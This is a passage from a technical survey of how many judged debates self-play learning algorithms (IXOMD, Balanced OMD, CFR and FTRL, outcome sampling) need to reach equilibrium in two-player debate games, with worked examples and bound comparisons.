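apart from smaller terms, where the sum runs over all n transcripts. Δ_ℓ is the largest change in value from one position to the next on the way to transcript ℓ, in other words the worst mistake that either side makes along it. Δ_* is the difference between the best opening and the second best. A transcript that contains an obvious blunder needs few plays. If no mistake costs more than ε, the sum grows to b^m/ε², the same order as XA + YB divided by ε².

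Kaufmann and Koolen tested the algorithms on 10,000 trees with three moves and ten options at each move, drawing the winning chance of each transcript uniformly between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the better algorithm used about 142,000 plays on average, compared with 2.25 million for an earlier method, and never picked a bad opening. For a tree of this size, (XA + YB)/ε² is 11.1 million. Part of the saving comes from the random values, which make many mistakes large.

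The rest of the saving may come from the easier goal of finding a good opening rather than an equilibrium. The same limits could also provide an equilibrium if sampling continued until the upper and lower limits on the whole game differed by at most ε. Alice would always choose the continuation with the highest lower limit, and Bob the one with the lowest upper limit. Alice would then be sure of getting at least the game's lower limit, and Bob of keeping her to at most its upper limit, so the exploitability gap could not exceed ε. In the worst case this takes on the order of b^m/ε² plays, ignoring logarithmic factors.

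Lower bounds for this problem resemble the exact case. For one tree with three openings and three replies to each, Kaufmann and Koolen calculate how a learner should divide its plays to be almost certain which opening is best. It needs all three replies to the best opening but only the strongest reply to each of the others, so four of the nine transcripts get no share. *Structured Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Huang, Ajallooeian and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to trees of any depth. It defines proof sets, which are groups of transcripts whose values are enough to show that an opening is worth at least, or at most, a certain amount. A learner has to play these transcripts often enough to rule out every set of winning chances that would make another opening best.

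Such bounds count the plays needed to confirm refutations once the learner has found them. They leave out many of the plays needed to find the refutations, because that number hardly grows as δ shrinks. In the earlier example with one weak point per bad opening, the search alone takes about b²/ε² debates. This is consistent with the calculation for the three-by-three tree, which describes only how the count grows as the required certainty increases. At an error rate of 10%, the lower bound for that tree is 457 plays, and the best algorithm tested used about 2,400.

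The latest result covers only two moves. Li, Nguyen and Jun (2026), in *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search*, fix the number of plays T in advance and bound the chance of ending with a bad opening. The bound falls exponentially in T/H₂, up to logarithmic factors, where H₂ measures the difficulty of the tree. If there are 100 transcripts and the relevant differences are all 0.1, H₂ is 10,000. The algorithm gradually drops transcripts that no longer need testing. If it dropped the one reply that refutes a bad opening and kept the others, the opening would look good, so under certain conditions it removes the whole opening instead. The upper and lower bounds don't match, so even for two moves the exact number of plays needed to learn a public tree remains open.

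### Questioning copies that share no memory

Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people about physics puzzles and found that dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by using ambiguous terms. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater argued that the iceberg's displacement would increase when the air escaped, so water would spill over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. Each meaning made a different step of the argument true, so the debater switched meanings depending on which step was challenged.

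Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the answer. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adapt its answer to the current attack. If the copies answer consistently, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under the meaning they give. If they don't, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. With human debaters, a partner who has read only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy.

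Barnes and colleagues say that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions for which a yes answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. Their example is a long computation whose intermediate states are too big for the judge to read. Alice describes three of these states and Bob has to say which half of the computation contains an error, but if her description is vague, she can later change her account of the middle state. To prevent this, copies of Alice from the start of the debate have to answer questions about any part of any state without knowing which half is in dispute. If they answer consistently, they have in effect written down the whole computation, and Bob can narrow the error down to one step.

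In game theory, the copies are a single player with imperfect recall, because no copy knows what the others have said. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) had already found the same class by studying players with imperfect recall in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*. If only the debater arguing for "yes" has imperfect recall, optimal play decides exactly NEXP. If only the debater arguing for "no" has it, the class is coNEXP, in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have proofs.

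Imperfect recall undermines the link between low regret and equilibrium. Suppose Bob questions two copies of Alice. Each copy says H or T without hearing the other, and Bob guesses a letter before hearing either answer. Alice wins if the copies agree and Bob's guess is wrong. If one coin flip could decide both answers, she would win half the time. If each copy flips its own coin, they agree only half the time, so she wins a quarter of the debates, which is the most that independent answers can guarantee.

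Now let both copies say H in half of the debates and T in the other half, while Bob guesses at random. Alice wins half of these debates. Averaging her probabilities at each question gives two independent coin flips, and this average policy wins only a quarter of them. Her payoff contains the product of two of her own probabilities, and the sequence form can't store that product as one number because the second copy doesn't know what the first one said. The equation that turns total regret into the exploitability gap of the average policies no longer holds.

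*No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) describes the same failure for counterfactual regret minimization, which reduces regret separately at each information set. A player's total regret is at most the sum of these local regrets if the player has perfect recall, but otherwise the total can stay high even when every local regret is small. Full knowledge of the game does not remove the problem, because deciding whether a forgetful player can secure a given payoff is NP-complete.

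Lanctot and colleagues prove that the method still works with some kinds of forgetting, where the positions a player confuses lead to equivalent games. The payoffs and chance probabilities must be proportional, and the opponent must not be able to notice any difference. Their example is a poker game with dice, in which a player who has rolled twice remembers only the total. The method had worked well on large poker games with imperfect recall before there was a theory to explain it. Cross-examination does not meet their conditions, because the answers that a copy can't remember are the ones Bob uses to expose a contradiction.

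Alice could regain perfect recall by fixing all her answers in a single opening move. With k yes-or-no questions, that move would have 2^k options. Twenty questions would give about a million options, so the general lower bound at ε = 0.1 would be about 100 million debates.

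## Estimating unplayed moves from one game

When both debaters have perfect recall, keeping regret low brings their average policies close to equilibrium. But calculating regret requires knowing how moves a debater did not make would have turned out, and one debate shows the result of only one line of play. Learning rules for bandit feedback estimate the missing results, and the number of debates they need depends largely on the quality of those estimates.

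### Dividing by the chance of having played

Take Alice's side, and call her loss in a debate 1 minus the verdict. Let x be the information set at which she makes her last statement and a the statement she makes there. In a public debate, the pair (x, a) records everything both sides have said up to that point, so call it a line. Against a fixed policy ν for Bob, the loss attached to a line is

$$\ell(x,a)=\sum_{z\ \text{through}\ (x,a)}\nu(z)\,c(z)\,\bigl(1-u(z)\bigr).$$

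This sum includes the probability that Bob's replies follow the line but leaves out Alice's move probabilities. Her expected loss is the sum of μ(x, a)·ℓ(x, a) over all lines, where μ(x, a) is the product of her move probabilities along the line, which the sequence form stores. If she knew ℓ for every line, she could compare all her strategies against this strategy of Bob's.

After one debate she knows a single line and a single verdict u. The importance-weighted estimator, which Kozuno and colleagues give in sequence form, sets

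$$\hat\ell(x,a)=\frac{1-u}{\mu(x,a)}$$

for the line she followed and zero for every other line. To see that it is right on average, note that a debate z occurs with probability μ(z)ν(z)c(z), and that μ(z) equals μ(x, a) for every debate through (x, a). Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\ell(x,a)\bigr]=\sum_{z\ \text{through}\ (x,a)}\mu(x,a)\,\nu(z)\,c(z)\,\frac{1-u(z)}{\mu(x,a)}=\ell(x,a).$$

Alice's probabilities cancel out, and Bob's aren't needed because his actual play already produces debates at the right rate. The only condition is that Alice has some chance of playing every line.

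In the small tree with sixteen verdicts, suppose both sides speak at random and the debate goes R, R, L, R, which Alice loses. She made two choices with probability 1/2 each, so the estimated loss for her line is 1/(1/4) = 4. The true figure is 1/4, because this defeat also requires two particular choices by Bob, each with probability 1/2. The estimate of 4 occurs in one debate out of sixteen, so the average is 4/16 = 1/4.

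### How noisy the estimate is

In the debate of six statements with ten options each, let Alice choose her three statements uniformly. She follows any line with probability 1/1,000, so one defeat enters her books as a loss of 1,000. Now take a complete plan that would lose half its debates against the current Bob. Her random statements agree with the plan once in 1,000 debates, whatever Bob says, and half of those debates are defeats. The estimate of the plan's loss is therefore 1,000 in one debate out of 2,000 and zero in the rest. Its mean is 0.5, as it should be, and its variance is

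$$\frac{1{,}000^2}{2{,}000}-0.5^2\approx 500.$$

If Alice played the plan, the variance of one result would be 0.25, and 25 debates would bring the standard error down to 0.1. With random statements, that takes about 50,000 debates, but the same debates also provide an estimate for every other plan.

Estimates can become even less reliable than under uniform play, because Alice comes to prefer some statements as training goes on. If she gives each of the three statements in a plan a probability of 0.01, she follows the plan about once in a million debates. In 100,000 debates, there is roughly a 10% chance that she tries it. If she tries it once and loses, its estimated loss averages 10 per debate, although no real loss exceeds 1. The learner may then avoid a good plan for a very long time.

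Fiegel and colleagues note that the unbiased estimator works well in expectation but varies too much to guarantee an ε-equilibrium with high probability. Farina and Sandholm (2021) also note, in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games*, that low expected regret isn't enough for convergence to a Nash equilibrium. An expected-regret bound typically compares the learner with a strategy fixed in advance, whereas the exploitability gap compares it with a best response chosen after training, which may be a strategy the learner dismissed through bad luck.

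### A small term in the denominator

Kozuno and colleagues borrow a remedy from research on bandits, called implicit exploration. They add a small constant γ to the denominator:

$$\tilde\ell(x,a)=\frac{1-u}{\mu(x,a)+\gamma}\quad\text{for the line played, and zero for the others.}$$

No estimate can now exceed 1/γ. The price is a bias. The calculation above, repeated with the new denominator, gives an average of ℓ(x, a)·μ(x, a)/(μ(x, a) + γ), which is always too low. For γ = 0.0001 the effect is as follows:

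| Alice's probability of the line | Unbiased weight | Weight with γ | Average estimate as a share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.99 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 909 | 91% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 1% |

The extra term hardly affects lines that Alice follows often. It makes lines she neglects look better than they are, so she returns to them sooner, which explains the method's name. This works only because the learner records losses. If it recorded wins, the same shrinkage would make neglected lines look worse. *Generalized Bandit Regret Minimizer Framework in Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Game* (Meng and Gao, 2022) therefore shifts and rescales the payoffs before adding the extra term, so that the recorded loss is never negative.

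The guarantee follows in a few steps. Fix a plan in advance, and let L be its true expected loss in one debate, L̂ the unbiased estimate and L̃ the one with γ. Kozuno and colleagues show that 2γL̃ is never more than log(1 + 2γL̂). The average of exp(2γL̃) is therefore at most 1 + 2γL, which in turn is at most exp(2γL). Multiplying over T debates, the average of exp(2γ·Σ(L̃ − L)) is at most 1. A positive quantity with average at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ

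$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\tilde L^t-L^t\bigr)\le\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on T or on how rarely Alice follows the plan. With γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01 it is about 23,000, so over ten million debates the bound on the overestimate is 0.0023 per debate. The unbiased estimator has no such bound, because one unlucky debate can add a million to its total.

Nobody knows the best response in advance, so the limit has to hold for every line at once. Kozuno and colleagues add up the limits over the lines that one strategy can use, which adds at most X·log(3HXA/δ)/(2γ) to the regret. The underestimates add at most γXA per debate, or γXAT in total. Increasing γ reduces the first term but increases the second. When γ shrinks like 1/√T, both terms grow like √T.

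### Outcome sampling

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) introduced estimates of this kind to the study of game trees. It builds on counterfactual regret minimization, which in its original form goes through the whole tree at every update. In the six-statement debate, one update would take a million verdicts. The paper's outcome sampling method plays a single game and updates only the information sets reached in that game.

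Suppose Alice speaks at random and wins. At her last information set, the win counts as 1,000. Her current policy makes the statement she chose a tenth of the time, so the policy's estimated value there is 100. The regret for not always making that statement rises by 900, and the regret for each of the other nine statements falls by 100. On average, these changes equal those from a full pass through the game tree. In a one-card poker game with 22 million positions, a full pass took 28 seconds and an outcome-sampling update took 46 millionths of a second.

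The same paper introduces external sampling, which samples Bob's statements but tries every option at each of Alice's turns. This avoids large weights, but one update in this debate takes 10³ = 1,000 verdicts. For the plan that loses half the time, one such update gives an estimate with variance 0.25, while the average of 1,000 outcome-sampling estimates has variance 0.5. Outcome sampling therefore needs only about twice as many verdicts for the same precision. External sampling also becomes impractical in larger games. In the board game Stratego, one update would visit more than 10^200 information sets, according to *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024).

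Lanctot and colleagues proved that outcome sampling has low regret with high probability if the learner samples every complete game with at least some probability q. The regret bound is proportional to 1/q and roughly proportional to 1/√δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% multiplies the bound by nine and the number of debates needed by almost ninety. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) replaces 1/√δ with √log(1/δ), which grows by less than 50% over the same range.

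The condition on q was the larger gap. Lanctot and colleagues suggested that a learner could also use the method online, against an opponent it does not control, by sometimes exploring. Farina and Sandholm found two problems with this. If the learner explores with a small probability at every turn, the guaranteed probability of playing a complete line is a product of small numbers, so the bound grows exponentially with depth. For example, a minimum probability of 0.01 for each of Alice's three statements guarantees only a one-in-a-million chance of playing the line. The regret bound then includes a factor of a million, and the resulting number of debates includes the square of that factor, a trillion.

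The other problem is that exploratory moves lose games, and those losses count as regret. More exploration makes the estimates steadier but adds a loss proportional to the number of games played. The 2009 theorem leaves out this loss. Farina and Sandholm's algorithm explores differently and accounts for it. Its regret over T games grows like T^(3/4), which would make the number of debates needed grow like 1/ε⁴.

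Someone who trains both debaters can avoid that loss, because it doesn't matter who wins a practice debate. Alice can explore while Bob plays his current policy, and then they swap. One algorithm by Bai and colleagues works this way, though each side then needs its own debates. The size of the weights is still a problem, and it depends on how Alice explores.

### Exploring in proportion to what lies below

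Suppose Alice has three openings. After the short one, she makes no more choices. After the medium one, she chooses one of ten statements, and after the long one, she makes two such choices. If we ignore Bob's replies for now, there are 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 lines.

| Opening | Lines below it | Weight of each line, uniform choice at every turn | Balanced probability of the opening | Weight of each line, balanced |
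|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 3 | 1/111 | 111 |
| Medium | 10 | 30 | 10/111 | 111 |
| Long | 100 | 300 | 100/111 | 111 |

Uniform exploration plays the one short line in a third of all debates and each long line in only 1 in 300. Balanced exploration picks each opening in proportion to the number of lines below it, so every line is equally likely to be played. If a line needs 25 plays for a standard error of 0.1, uniform exploration takes about 7,500 debates to play every line at least 25 times on average, while balanced exploration takes about 2,800.

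The difference can be far larger in deep trees. Suppose Alice has up to ten turns, with three options at each. On the first nine turns, two options end the debate and the third continues it. On the tenth, all three end it. There are only 21 lines. Uniform exploration reaches each of the three deepest lines with probability 1/3^10, or about 1 in 59,000, while balanced exploration reaches every line with probability 1/21.

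Farina and colleagues introduced this strategy and proved that it gives every sequence of a player's moves a probability of at least 1 divided by the number of such sequences. Bai and colleagues use a separate balanced policy for each step of the game, choosing moves in proportion to the number of information sets they lead to at that step. They prove that, for any policy μ, the ratios μ(x, a)/μ*(x, a) over all of a player's moves at one step add up to the number of those moves, where μ* is the balanced policy for that step. If uniform exploration replaces μ*, the total at step h can be larger by a factor of A^(h−1).

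Bai and colleagues also use the balanced policy in the estimator, making its denominator μ(x, a) + γμ*(x, a). In a debate with a single final verdict, the underestimates then add at most γ of error per debate instead of γXA, because the balanced policy's loss can't exceed 1. By the property of the ratios, the overestimates add about XA·log(3HXA/δ)/(2γ) instead of X·log(3HXA/δ)/(2γ). With the best choice of γ, each error is the square root of their product, which is now smaller by a factor of X. Combined with an update rule that is balanced in the same way, this makes the number of debates needed proportional to XA instead of X²A.

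Balancing requires knowing the shape of the game tree in advance. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, because one pass through the tree is enough to learn it, and Fiegel and colleagues have an algorithm that estimates what it needs during play. In a debate of fixed length with the same number of options at every turn, uniform exploration is already balanced. In such a debate, a balanced term with γ = 0.1 equals a constant term of 0.0001 for Alice's third statement. Balancing would matter if a debater could concede early or if some openings left much more to argue about.

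Balanced exploration helps little with free text. If every statement can be any string up to a fixed length, each opening has the same number of continuations, so balanced exploration means generating text at random.

### Leaving out the long product

Liu and colleagues avoid the product of probabilities by estimating a different quantity. Suppose that Alice, at her third turn, considers a statement that would win 60% of the time from there. Both sides have chosen uniformly among ten options so far. Three numbers can describe the statement:

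- The Q-value is its expected payoff from that position, 0.6.
- The counterfactual value multiplies this by the chance that Bob's two statements lead there, 1/100, which gives 0.006.
- The trajectory Q-value also multiplies by the chance of Alice's own two earlier statements, another 1/100, which gives 0.00006.

Counterfactual regret minimization uses the second number. To estimate that number from one debate, Alice must divide by the probability of everything she said. To estimate the third number, she divides only by the probability of the statement in question, because the third number already includes the chance of reaching the position. This reduces her largest weight from 1,000 to 10.

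The values of all ten statements at that information set shrink by the same factor of 100, so their order does not change. But the learning steps become smaller, and their size changes whenever Alice revises her earlier statements. Liu and colleagues need several assumptions to control the step size. The learner must keep a minimum probability for every option, so the factor stays bounded. It must also learn more slowly at early turns than at late ones, so the factor changes gradually while the later statements adapt. The game must also include a penalty on extreme policies, weighted by the probability with which both players reach each information set.

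Under these conditions, they prove that the distances between the learner's policies and the equilibrium of the modified game add up to order √T over T games, with high probability. At least one of the policies is then within order 1/√T of that equilibrium. They call this best-iterate convergence, and it removes the need to store an average policy. If the penalty is small, the modified game's equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of the original game.

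The theorem does not give the number of debates needed in terms of XA + YB. Its conditions involve constants that depend on the game, and its proof still divides by Alice's probability of reaching each position. In practice, the method seems to work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. Liu and colleagues tested it on four small games with the same learning rate at every information set, and it ended closer to equilibrium than outcome sampling in all four. In Liar's Dice, Fiegel and colleagues' balanced algorithm did slightly better, with an exploitability of 0.167 against 0.174. Liu and colleagues credit these results to both the penalty and the absence of importance weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much removing the weights helps by itself.

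With best-iterate convergence, the learner must also find out which of its policies came close to equilibrium. Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability at regular intervals, which is easy when the whole game is in memory. Two debaters who see only the verdicts in their own debates would have to train a new opponent against each candidate policy, which would take more debates.

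## Self-play algorithms that come close to the minimum

A learner that can estimate the results of unplayed moves must still decide how far to change its policy after each game, because it needs many games if the changes are too small and reacts to noise if they are too large. Between 2021 and 2023, better update rules reduced the number of games proven to be enough from high powers of X to XA + YB, which matches the lower bound apart from logarithms and powers of H.

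The table below lists these guarantees for tabular learners. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) build a model of the whole game, and S is the number of states in that model, regardless of what the players can see. The third row comes from *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games*, by Farina and co-authors (2021). OMD stands for online mirror descent, CFR for counterfactual regret minimization and FTRL for "follow the regularized leader". The last column applies each formula, without H, to the debate of six statements with ten options each, at ε = 0.1.

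| Algorithm | Episodes needed, apart from logarithms | Six statements, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sandholm | S²AB/ε² | 1.2 × 10^14 |
| Farina and Sandholm | a polynomial in X, Y, A and B, divided by ε⁴ | not specified |
| Farina and co-authors | (X⁴A³ + Y⁴B³)/ε² | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| IXOMD | H²(X²A + Y²B)/ε² | 1.0 × 10^13 |
| Balanced CFR | H⁴(XA + YB)/ε² | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| Balanced OMD | H³(XA + YB)/ε² | 1.1 × 10^8 |
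| Adaptive FTRL | H²(XA + YB)/ε² | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| Balanced FTRL | H(XA + YB)/ε² | 1.1 × 10^8 |

The first three rows follow Bai and colleagues, and the powers of H in the other rows follow Fiegel and colleagues. Kozuno and colleagues, who introduced IXOMD, give better bounds for two of the earlier algorithms. Their bound is X²A + Y²B for Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm and, only in expectation, X²A² + Y²B² for the one by Farina and co-authors. The main terms of their own regret bound imply one factor of H for IXOMD, not two.

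### Learning the whole game first

The most direct approach is to learn the game and then solve it. Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm builds a model from the games it plays, puts confidence limits around the estimated probabilities, and computes its strategies from an optimistic version of that model. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm samples the model from a Bayesian posterior instead. According to Bai and colleagues, the sampling method takes about SAB/ε² episodes if the prior is correct.

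In a public debate, learning the whole game takes far fewer judged debates than you would expect from S²AB, because the only unknowns are the verdicts. Suppose a trainer can make the two debaters produce any transcript. If it plays each of the million transcripts about 3,700 times, for a total of 3.7 × 10^9 debates, then with 98% probability every average verdict is within 0.05 of the truth. Working backward through these averages then gives strategies with an exploitability gap of at most 0.1, because each of the two payoffs in the gap is off by at most 0.05.

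This method is wasteful when the debaters can't see each other's statements, because there are still a million transcripts but XA + YB is only 2,220. The other algorithms in the table store numbers for each debater's own information sets and never estimate the verdict on a particular transcript. Each debater can also run its own copy of the algorithm, knowing only its own observations, moves and payoffs.

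### One debate in Balanced OMD

After each episode, online mirror descent looks for a policy that would have had a lower estimated loss but is still close to the current policy:

$$\mu^{t+1}=\arg\min_{\mu}\left\{\eta\sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a)\,\tilde\ell^{\,t}(x,a)+D(\mu\,\|\,\mu^t)\right\}.$$

The learning rate η sets the balance between the two aims. IXOMD measures closeness by the dilated KL distance,

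$$D(\mu\,\|\,\mu')=\sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a)\,\log\frac{\mu(a\mid x)}{\mu'(a\mid x)},$$

where μ(a|x) is the probability of choosing a at information set x, and μ(x, a) is the sequence-form weight of that choice. The distance compares the two policies at each information set and gives more weight to the sets that the new policy's own moves are likely to reach. Balanced OMD uses the same sum but divides each term by μ\*(x, a), the probability that balanced exploration would give to the same sequence of moves:

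$$D^{\mathrm{bal}}(\mu\,\|\,\mu')=\sum_{x,a}\frac{\mu(x,a)}{\mu^*(x,a)}\,\log\frac{\mu(a\mid x)}{\mu'(a\mid x)}.$$

Suppose Alice runs Balanced OMD in the small tree with sixteen verdicts. She starts by choosing L and R with equal probability everywhere. Let γ be 0.1 and η be 0.5, which is far larger than the theory recommends but makes the changes easy to see. The debate goes R, R, L, R, and Alice loses. Her policy and the balanced policy both give her two statements a combined probability of 1/4, so her estimated loss for that line is 1/(0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25), or about 3.64.

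The update begins at her last turn, after the opening R, R. She multiplies the probability of L, the statement she made, by exp(−η·μ\*·3.64) = exp(−0.5 × 0.25 × 3.64) ≈ 0.635, which lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.317. She leaves the probability of R at 0.5, then divides both by their sum, 0.817, to get new probabilities of 0.39 for L and 0.61 for R.

Alice also uses the total of 0.817 to update her opening. She multiplies the probability of opening with R by 0.817², or 0.668. The exponent is the balanced probability of the opening, 1/2, divided by that of the full line, 1/4. After rescaling, she opens with R 40% of the time and L 60%.

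Alice has changed her policy at two of her five information sets. In the larger debate she would change it at three out of 10,101. The estimated loss is zero at all the others, so a change there would only increase the distance. Bai and colleagues prove that this short calculation solves the minimisation over the whole tree exactly. When the verdict is simply a win or a loss, only the loser updates their policy after each debate. If Alice had won, her estimated loss would have been zero, and Bob would have updated his policy instead.

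The theorem applies to the average of all the policies used in training. This average is easy to maintain in a table, but averaging neural networks is much harder. Kozuno and colleagues show how to do most of the averaging during training, storing numbers only for the information sets that have come up.

### The term that loses a factor of X

The regret bounds for IXOMD and Balanced OMD each have three parts. Two of them cover errors in the loss estimates, and the third covers the updates. This third part contains a distance term, for how far the first policy is from the best plan, and a movement term, for how much the policy shifts after each noisy estimate. Leaving out smaller terms, the two proofs give:

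| Algorithm | Distance term | Movement term |
|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | X log A/η | η(1 + H)XA·T |
| Balanced OMD | XA log A/η | ηH³T |

A higher learning rate reduces the distance term and increases the movement term. At the best rate, their sum is twice the square root of their product. The product contains X²A for IXOMD and only XA for Balanced OMD, because balancing multiplies the distance term by A but removes a factor of XA from the movement term.

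Balanced OMD needs fewer games than IXOMD because it adjusts the learning rate for each line. If some lines have a probability of 1/3 and others 1/59,000, the estimated losses are much larger for the rare lines. IXOMD uses the same learning rate η for every line, so a rate low enough for the rare lines is too low for the common ones. Balanced OMD multiplies η by μ\*, which lowers the rate for rare lines to offset their larger estimates.

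In a debate of fixed length with the same number of options at every turn, balanced exploration gives every complete line the same probability, and one learning rate suits them all. IXOMD's extra factor of X then comes only from loose bounds in its proof. For Bob in the six-statement debate, X is his 101,010 information sets and A is his ten options. The sum of his true losses over all lines can't exceed 1,000, because a Bob who speaks at random follows each line with probability 1/1,000 and can't lose more than one verdict. Kozuno and colleagues bound that sum by XA, about a million. Any one plan reaches at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 information sets, but the proof also allows for a plan that reaches all X.

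With these figures, the same proof replaces X²A, which is about 10^11, with a product of about 1.1 million. Bob has 1,010,100 pairs of information set and option, so the result is of the same order as the lower bound. For such debates, IXOMD can keep the same distance and needs only different values of γ and η. This agrees with Fiegel and colleagues' finding that tuned versions of these algorithms perform similarly in small games.

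Balanced weights are also unnecessary when the learner sees how every line would have done. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) shows that the plain dilated distance is then the best choice, apart from logarithmic factors. This distance gives regret of order √(T log N), where N is the number of complete plans. For Bob, log N is about 2,556, so self-play would take about 256,000 rounds at ε = 0.1, but each round would use the verdicts on all million transcripts.

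### A separate learner at every information set

Balanced CFR divides Alice's problem into many small ones. Her regret is what she would gain by switching from her current policy to the best plan in hindsight. She can switch one turn at a time, following the plan at her first turn only, then at her first two, and then at all three. The gains from these steps add up to her regret. Each gain depends only on her choices at one turn, at the information sets that the plan reaches, with her current policy kept for later turns.

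If regret is low at every information set, total regret is therefore low too. In the six-statement debate, any plan of Alice's reaches at most 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 information sets, so at most 111 local regrets count at once. Each local learner uses Hedge, which multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the option's estimated loss. As in Balanced OMD, the learning rate at each information set is η times the balanced probability.

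To estimate the losses at a given turn, Alice plays the balanced policy up to and including that turn and her current policy afterwards. Each turn therefore needs its own debate. With three turns, Alice plays three debates against Bob's current policy, and then Bob plays three against hers, so a round takes six episodes, or 2H in general. Bai and colleagues prove that about H³(XA + YB)/ε² rounds are enough, which gives the factor of H⁴ in the table. The extra episodes make the estimates predictable. For example, the weight for Alice's third statement is always 1,000, however unlikely her current policy has made it.

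The local learners can also use regret matching, which plays each option with probability proportional to how much Alice regrets not having played it, and ignores options with negative regret. Regret matching has no learning rate to tune, and most practical versions of CFR use it. Its guarantee is weaker by a factor of the number of options, with XA² + YB² in place of XA + YB.

*Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) introduces a later algorithm, LocalOMD, which reduces a round to two episodes. Each player has one fixed policy for exploring at all turns. In the first episode, Alice explores against Bob's current policy, and in the second they swap. Because the exploring policy never changes, the updates at each information set need importance weights only for the current action, not for the whole sequence that led there. With the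 best exploring policy and learning rates, LocalOMD needs about H³(XA + YB)/ε² episodes. With any other exploring policy that gives every line some chance, the count still grows like 1/ε², but the constant depends on the policy and the game.

### Learning without a map of the tree

The balanced algorithms need to know in advance which information sets can follow each of the player's moves, but not the probabilities or the payoffs. Balanced FTRL uses this knowledge most effectively. After each episode, it adds up all the estimated losses so far and chooses the policy that minimizes this total plus a penalty for being too predictable. Mirror descent uses only the latest loss and the current policy.

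To define the penalty, Fiegel and colleagues imagine an opponent who leads the player to each possible next information set with probability proportional to the number of actions in the tree below it. Against this opponent, a policy gives each action at a given depth some probability of being played, and the penalty is lower when these probabilities are more even. The resulting guarantee has one factor of H instead of Balanced OMD's three. If every information set has the same number of actions, making γ and the learning rate vary exponentially with depth removes the last factor too. Both guarantees match their lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

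IXOMD doesn't need a map, only a list of the options available at each position that comes up. Adaptive FTRL doesn't need a map either, and it still has a guarantee proportional to XA + YB. It replaces the imagined opponent with estimates of what the real opponent does. Every time Alice makes a move, the algorithm adds about 1/μ to a counter for that move, where μ is the probability of all her moves up to that point.

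Suppose Alice follows a line with probability 1/1,000, and Bob's replies allow that line in one debate out of 100. The line then occurs once in 100,000 debates, and each time the algorithm adds 1,000 to the line's counter. On average the counter grows by 1/100 per debate, which equals Bob's contribution to the line's probability. The algorithm divides both γ and the learning rate by one plus the counter. Positions that Bob seldom allows keep a high learning rate, since they contribute little to Alice's total loss and she can take larger steps there. An earlier turn never gets a higher rate than a later turn on the same path.

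Adaptive FTRL, which works without the map, needs more games than Balanced FTRL by a factor of H and a further factor of log T. It also uses the total number of actions to set its learning rate. If that number is unknown, the algorithm can start from a guess and double it whenever it proves too small.

What it takes to know the tree of a debate depends on where the statements come from. If every turn offers ten fixed options and every debate has six statements, counting is enough. If a language model instead writes the ten options for each position, and they stay fixed from then on, mapping the tree takes one call to the model for each of the 111,111 positions at which somebody has to speak, but no verdicts. Where human judgments are the scarce resource, these calls matter little. Alice's map must include Bob's options too, because his replies determine which information sets she can reach.

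If the model wrote ten new statements every time a position came up, positions after the opening would almost never recur. The tree would keep growing, and an algorithm that stores a table would have almost no earlier data on the positions it reached. Adaptive FTRL can add new positions as they appear, but it can learn from them only if they recur. A pool of questions that rarely repeat would cause the same problem.

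### How close the guarantees come

The published theorems contain explicit constants, so we can calculate how many debates they require in the running example. The figures below assume six public statements with ten options each, ε = 0.1 and 98% confidence. H is 3 because a debater's own tree has three turns.

| Method | Debates required by the guarantee |
|---|---|
| IXOMD | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Adaptive FTRL | 1.4 × 10^14 |
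| Balanced OMD | 4.6 × 10^12 |
| Balanced FTRL | 2.9 × 10^11 |
| Playing every transcript 3,700 times | 3.7 × 10^9 |

With the powers of H and the constants included, Balanced OMD's bound is about 240 times smaller than IXOMD's. Leaving them out would give a factor of about 90,000. Adaptive FTRL's theorem requires almost 500 times as many debates as Balanced FTRL's, mostly because of larger constants and logarithms, since its extra factor of H is only 3 here. The version of Balanced FTRL that removes the last H requires more debates than the original, because with only three turns its larger constants outweigh the saving.

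When a debate is public and the trainer controls both sides, playing every transcript takes fewer debates than any of the four guarantees. But when neither debater can see the other's statements, Balanced FTRL's guarantee falls to 4.7 × 10^8 debates, while estimating every transcript to the same accuracy still takes 3.7 × 10^9. All these figures are upper limits, and actual learning may be much faster.

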